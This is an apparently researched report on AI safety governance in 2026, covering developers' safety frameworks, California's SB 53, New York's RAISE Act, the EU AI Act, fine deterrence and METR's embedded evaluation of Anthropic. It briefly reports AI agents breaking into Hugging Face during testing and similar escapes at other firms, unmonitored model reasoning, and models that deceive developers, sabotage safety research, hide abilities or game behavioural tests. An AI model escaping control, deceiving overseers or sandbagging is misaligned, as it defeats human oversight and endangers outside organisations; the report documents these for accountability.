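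This argument is stronger for pauses than for some other safeguards. If Anthropic stopped work, a careless competitor might take its place. But protecting Claude's weights from theft makes the world safer whatever competitors do, since a stolen model is dangerous even if other models are on sale. Such protection may slow the company down, which is presumably why Anthropic would not promise the strictest protection on its own.

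OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both tied their promises to rivals' conduct about a year earlier. OpenAI may relax a safeguard in response to a rival only if it confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind reasoned that its measures would protect society only if all the relevant companies took similar ones. OpenAI's version is easier to check because the company must announce when it uses the exception.

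The companies also set different thresholds for AI-accelerated research. OpenAI's critical threshold, in its April 2025 framework, includes a sustained fivefold acceleration, with each new generation of models taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and Google DeepMind refers to a substantial acceleration over historical rates but gives no number. Anthropic would reach its threshold earlier than OpenAI, but its rule is weaker because it allows development to continue, while OpenAI would have to stop further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

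### OpenAI's second framework and its safety cases

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Under SB 53, OpenAI can face penalties for breaking its own published framework. Its older Preparedness Framework remained in force. Not For Private Gain compared the two frameworks and found the new one narrower in several ways.

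| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Decisions on thresholds and safeguards | Responsibility of an internal Safety Advisory Group | No such assignment |
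| Models that only staff use | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

Not For Private Gain describes this as a sign that OpenAI may not be committed to the promises it left out. A more ordinary explanation is that lawyers rarely advise a company to promise a regulator more than the law requires. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. Either way, OpenAI can break its most demanding promises, such as stopping development, without a penalty under SB 53.

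Within months, OpenAI had to act on that promise. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI designated Astra, a model it was preparing to release, as having critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had intended to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level, because the framework contained no safeguards for that level. By September it had not done so. It had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, and had last changed it 17 months earlier. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, announced new safeguards and promised an update, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

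The campaigners object that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the framework should have specified in advance. That seems right, though OpenAI recognised the threshold and acted on it. The framework was less useful in the Hugging Face incident in July. The framework covered models in internal use, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its tools for monitoring the models' written reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved.

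In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case requires staff to give positive reasons for confidence, and a reviewer can reject it for poor testing, whereas a threshold lets staff go ahead if their tests find no dangerous ability, even if the tests were poor.

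Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already moved toward arguments of this kind. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid, but it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The strictness of a safety case therefore depends on who judges it, and Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually do this. OpenAI's new reviews would also come too late for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

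### Studies of whether companies keep their word

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score each company on public evidence that it was meeting them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

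The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54% (17 × 16 ÷ 5). These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it kept that security secret, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders cannot verify the commitments than that companies are breaking them.

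At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published frameworks by the end of 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic signed, but its 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise because it now requires a delay only in the two competitive situations. Anthropic can reply that it remains free to pause at any time, but that is not a commitment to pause.

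Even a simple promise to be open can lead to disputes. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British members of parliament had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a full account of its safety tests. Google published a first account weeks after the release and maintained that it was keeping its promises. The dispute arose partly because Google had called the March release experimental, and the commitments do not say exactly when a company must publish its test results.

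*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The scores depend on the assumption that AI developers should work like nuclear or aviation companies, which have decades of accident data. They also predate the changes of 2026 and grade only the text of the frameworks, so a company could score well and ignore its own rules.

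Information about whether developers follow their frameworks comes mostly from the developers themselves. After its framework's first year, Anthropic reported four lapses, according to the framework's version history. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design tests in one area around the safety margin it had promised. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. Few companies volunteer such details. A company hiding serious breaches might also admit to small ones, but the disclosure made it possible to compare what went wrong with how Anthropic changed the rules. Anthropic has since committed to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its procedures. The review will not cover whether its decisions were safe.

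### Learning or drift

After finishing its tests three days late, Anthropic doubled the time allowed between them from three months to six. It said the shorter schedule had forced staff to run frequent tests when they could have been running better ones. That could well be true, but a company that found the rule inconvenient would say the same thing, and most of the changes in these frameworks raise this doubt.

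*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, people who thought the company had bound itself had misread the policy. But a promise that a company can drop if competitors don't match it is not a very credible commitment, and Anthropic had benefited from people thinking the promise was stronger. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

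In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, takes a position between these. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It welcomes the risk reports and the roadmap but notes that both still rely largely on the company's own account. It also worries that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

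The timing of a change is one of the better clues to whether a company has learned something or is drifting from its commitments. A company that has learned something can usually revise a rule well before it affects a product, whereas a drifting company tends to change the rule when it is about to become burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It explained that the relevant threats, mainly large numbers of ordinary users getting past the safeguards, did not depend on a few skilled insiders stealing the model. The explanation is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing six months earlier.

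What a company replaces the old rule with also matters. When Anthropic gave the trustees power over outside reviews, it made things harder for itself and gained nothing obvious in return, which suggests that it had learned something. The November declaration is harder to interpret. Anthropic had narrowed the threshold in July and still declared it met without waiting for proof, which a company rewriting rules to avoid them would not do. But by then, crossing the threshold no longer required Anthropic to stop anything, so the declaration is much weaker evidence than it would have been under the 2025 rules.

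Outsiders could better judge a change to a safety rule if developers published the test results that led to it and later reported whether it had the effect they predicted. Anthropic, for example, could report whether its six-monthly tests found abilities that its quarterly tests had missed.

Anthropic said it dropped its unilateral commitment because competitors might not follow. Requiring every competitor to meet the same standard would remove that reason, so a company that still resisted the old rule would show that it had some other motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive asks for such a standard through legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

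## Laws that make published promises enforceable

Amodei's proposal would add to existing laws in California, New York and the European Union (EU). All three laws build on safety frameworks, which the leading developers were publishing before any law required them to. In the two states, a developer writes its own framework but must publish and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. The EU puts the basic duties into the law itself, and most developers use a framework to show that they comply.

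Legislators chose this approach because they knew too little to write detailed technical rules and were afraid to wait until they knew more. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53, the California law, as a way out of that dilemma. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials power to check it. The idea also appeals to people who usually distrust regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, endorses mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

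The table gives the main terms as of December 2026. The American terms come from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and a summary by the law firm Davis Polk.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU AI Act: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for developers active in New York | Developers of models trained with over 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue |
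| What they must publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Summary of training data; summary of the framework where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for registration | European Commission |
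| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed another Wiener bill, which would have required safety tests of some models before release. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models that only its own staff use. It does not require any particular test.

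The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

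Much of what developers report stays secret. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals once a year.

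SB 53 also does little to stop a company from rewriting its promises. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On its face, this lets a company weaken a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public weeks later, although the report it must publish with the model might reveal the change.

### New York's RAISE Act

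New York legislators passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have required reasonable safeguards and prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, does not include the prohibition.

What remains of New York's act is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects. They must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so they cannot gain time by delaying a formal finding. They also need the state's agreement to send summaries of internal risks less often than every three months. But SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and New York's act does not.

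New York also has a regulator for this purpose, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must register with it and share its costs, or pay $1,000 a day. The office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

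Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that it also requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does. California's legislators had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped them to meet opponents' objections, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

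### The EU AI Act

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of what the developer has promised. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

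The law is vague about how to do this, so independent experts drew up a code of practice, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to writing a framework, following it and giving it to the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only if doing so would help to assess or reduce the risks. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

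OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, which is legal, but it must show that it complies with the act in some other way. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Neither American state gave its officials a comparable power in these laws.

### What the fines deter

A company that is tempted to break a rule can compare what it would gain with the penalty it should expect:

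Expected penalty = chance of having to pay × fine

Take a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year. It has a new model that should bring in a tenth of that, and its framework requires two more weeks of tests. Skipping the tests would be worth about $77 million:

$20 billion × 0.1 × 14/365 = $76.7 million

Assume that the company has a one-in-two chance of paying the maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue | Expected penalty |
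|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | $0.5 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | $300 million |

In California, skipping the tests would be profitable even if the company were certain to be fined for one violation. The attorney general would have to prove 77 separate violations to cancel out the gain, and SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. Under the EU's maximum fine, skipping the tests stops being profitable once the chance of paying that fine reaches about 13% (76.7 ÷ 600).

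One in two is also a generous guess for California. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, insiders' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

A fixed fine takes the smallest share of revenue from the biggest companies. For a developer just over the $500 million revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The $20 billion company takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Legislators in both states had considered larger fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million.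 Even $30 million is well below $77 million, so the larger fines would not have changed this company's decision either.

The comparison makes the EU's penalties look somewhat tougher than they are. Three percent is the maximum, fines must be proportionate, and the Commission appears not to have fined any developer for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. The comparison also leaves out every cost except the fine. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, so if news of a lawsuit lowered its share price by 0.1%, its shareholders would lose $1.3 billion. State fines may deter developers mainly because an official has to announce the breach to collect them. That deterrent depends on investors objecting to the breach, and some might prefer the earlier launch.

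### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

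OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on a benchmark of autonomous work.

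OpenAI may have meant the rule that way from the start, but explaining a rule on the day it would apply in effect means choosing its meaning after seeing the test results. SB 53 excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI had promised, not just whether it was sincere.

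No court has been asked to rule on the alleged breach of SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it appears to have brought no case under the law since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

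### A gap in the law and OpenAI's request to close it

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

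The law's failure to cover the hack was partly deliberate. The California Legislature analysis shows that amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Developers therefore don't have to report many near misses, which could warn regulators before harm occurs. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener now considers the omission a mistake.

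On 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection of developers' internal controls. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI's letter to Newsom called for shutdown controls and independent audits. OpenAI has separately supported four California bills, two of which would set up independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

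A year earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks in place of separate state rules, in the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Calvin found its later praise of the law "a little funny", but he welcomed the company's more recent request because policymakers are still surprised to hear that a model can be dangerous before its release.

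OpenAI could gain from such a change, since it was already rebuilding its monitoring after the break-in and its competitors would have to pay for theirs. Fortune (2026) reported the objection that new companies couldn't easily afford the staff, monitoring technology and review committees, which would protect established ones. Legislators could meet much of this objection by tying any new duties to the $500 million revenue line. OpenAI's self-interest isn't a reason to reject the proposal. If its agents could break into another company during a test, other developers' agents could too, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

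### Why a binding promise may be a smaller one

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer is considering a strict testing rule that it thinks it has a 20% chance of breaking at some point, and that a breach has a 50% chance of leading to the maximum fine. Adopting the rule then has an expected cost:

California: 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000

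EU-sized fine: 0.2 × 0.5 × $600 million = $60 million

A developer can avoid being fined for breaking a rule by leaving that rule out of its published promises. So if developers can choose what they promise, larger fines make them more likely to keep their promises but also give them more reason to make weak ones.

Critics think OpenAI has already responded in this way. The Midas Project's complaint in February relied on the Preparedness Framework, and three months later OpenAI published its narrower Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, which Not For Private Gain calls "watered-down". The timing fits the critics' theory, but OpenAI would have needed some framework for the EU anyway, because the Commission's power to fine began that August.

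But OpenAI still applied its stronger promise, the Preparedness Framework, to its Astra model, so the law has not simply replaced that promise with a weaker one. The law also covers the stronger promise in part, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements in any document about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could probably drop a voluntary rule without penalty, but it would take a legal risk if it broke the rule while publicly claiming to follow it.

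Minimum content rules would address the problem more directly. For instance, if the law required every large developer to test whether new models could help people make biological weapons, a company would no longer benefit from leaving that test out of its framework. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could lawfully publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing because it considers the risks unimportant.

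The EU comes closest to setting a real minimum, since Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks even if they have promised nothing. New York's regulator could use its rulemaking power to move in the same direction. Critics usually object that legislators would write today's methods into law just as those methods go out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges this risk and proposes letting an expert agency update the standards. That seems workable for basic duties such as testing before release and protecting model weights, which have changed little since the first frameworks. It is harder for capability thresholds, which the companies themselves keep revising.

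### Federal attempts to override state law

Opponents of state regulation argue that 50 sets of rules would slow innovation and be especially hard on start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from President Donald Trump's main budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

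Only Congress or a court can override a state law, not an executive order, so the administration's main tools are lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal money. Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop New York from completing the RAISE Act or Illinois from passing its own law. The laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions, so a developer can comply with all three using largely the same documents. This weakens the complaint that developers would face 50 different sets of rules. KPMG (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice.

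Congress could still replace these state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override other state law but adopt much of what the three states require, and it would require large developers to be audited by independent organisations licensed by a federal agency. Such a law would be stronger than SB 53. If Congress instead overrode state law without replacing it, developers could break their published promises at will, because SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it.

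OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that Congress eventually turns into a national one. SB 53 makes a small allowance for this by permitting California to let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead, if that standard is at least as strict. Davis Polk notes that no such standard exists yet.

### The EU's delay and the White House Accord

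The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of these duties was due to begin. The delay shows that politicians can revise deadlines already set in law, though it does not affect the duties on general-purpose models described above.

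Governments have meanwhile kept collecting voluntary promises. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised external testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is more specific. It is also voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), and "super intelligence" is just the administration's term for AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for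 external auditor* (2026).

These deadlines make the promises easy to check, since by January each company either will or won't have an auditor. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but if it falsely told the public that it had an independent auditor for its most dangerous models, California could treat that as a misleading statement under SB 53. It is harder to tell what the auditors will measure, because the Accord's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired auditors.

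## Evaluators, insiders, courts and the press

An attorney general, a director or a stockholder can act only on what they know, and most of what they know about an AI developer comes from the developer itself. They can also learn from outside evaluators, public rankings, employees who speak up, and lawsuits that force a company to hand over documents. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside in 2026, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December.

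### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The outside evaluator METR tried to measure that pace in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

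Some of the most useful data concerned models Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR learned how these models scored and when most employees got access to them. Someone who watches only public launches would miss the period when a stronger model is already helping to build its successor. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

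To estimate the acceleration, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
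| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well it applies to other work. It is still far better evidence than informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own jobs. Research as a whole may speed up by less, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days can still wait weeks for a training run.

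METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the gain, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old rate:

2.0 − 0.8 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 1.2

Anthropic's threshold uses this higher rate as its baseline, so METR's central figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2.0 ÷ 1.2), short of the required doubling. At three times the old rate, the same calculation gives 2.1, which exceeds the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

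### Who decides what the public sees

Readers cannot settle that disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it.

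Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, Brinsa reports. This reason is consistent with Anthropic's stated purpose, since helping other laboratories go faster could make the race more dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the text.

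METR's second November publication reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research, and it shows what a reader with access to the private version can add. Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold in the public version, while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

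The public statement was not false, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it was. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. They disagreed about whether an early warning had already been triggered, and a company's wording on such a borderline judgment deserves outside review.

Anthropic also limited what METR could examine. Midway through the work, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. That figure would have been one of the few hard numbers on how a developer splits its resources between its purpose and capability progress.

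### Can an invited evaluator be a check?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to employees' and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

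*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to withdraw from an audit. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

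METR's record is better than this suggests. In May it published a plainly unfavourable review of Anthropic's February risk report, which it would have softened if it valued good relations with the company above all else. METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

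The complaint about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor can demand records and punish a refusal, while METR works at Anthropic only because Anthropic lets it. The company could decline individual requests for data, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. To resemble bank supervisors, embedded evaluators will need a legal right to enter and see records, which no American law in force gives them. Mowshowitz endorses an alternative proposed by the journalist Kelsey Piper, a congressional subpoena of Anthropic, which would let legislators read the redacted evidence without disclosing it to competitors.

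Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, describes a problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that better access would not solve. Auditors check claims against a standard, but developers seldom make structured, verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. A model may score well on a behavioural test because it behaves well, or because training taught it to do well on such tests. For now, evaluators are more useful gathering and publishing evidence than certifying that a company is safe, so redactions do more damage than they would in an ordinary audit.

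### Rankings of disclosure and safety

METR studied one company closely, whereas rankings compare many, mostly on what the companies have made public. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which gives a developer one point for each of 100 facts it discloses, such as where its training data came from or how much computing power it used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall may reflect harder questions and newly added companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. IBM scored 95. The leading AI companies scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that they avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little to gain from a high one.

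The index is a poor guide to conduct because a company could gain points for fully describing a reckless practice. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI, tries to assess conduct as well in its *AI Safety Index*. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Summer 2026 edition. The table compares the Summer 2026 grades with those from the two previous editions.

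| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |

Anthropic's grade did not change in a year when it rewrote its safety framework and began publishing regular risk reports. The experts may have thought the improvements and the weakened commitments cancelled out, or the scale may be too coarse to reflect either. No company got more than a C− on "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping very powerful AI under control.

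The graders gave Anthropic the top grade but criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Iran that killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, told Krishan that Anthropic's rules are flawed because they restrict types of use and not outcomes. A grade averaged over 37 indicators can hide a failure on one that many people would consider more important than the other 36.

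### Employees who speak up

Employees see things that a company would leave out of its reports, but they risk their jobs if they talk. California's general whistleblower law protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a superior. That left a gap for AI, because a developer can do something very dangerous without breaking any law.

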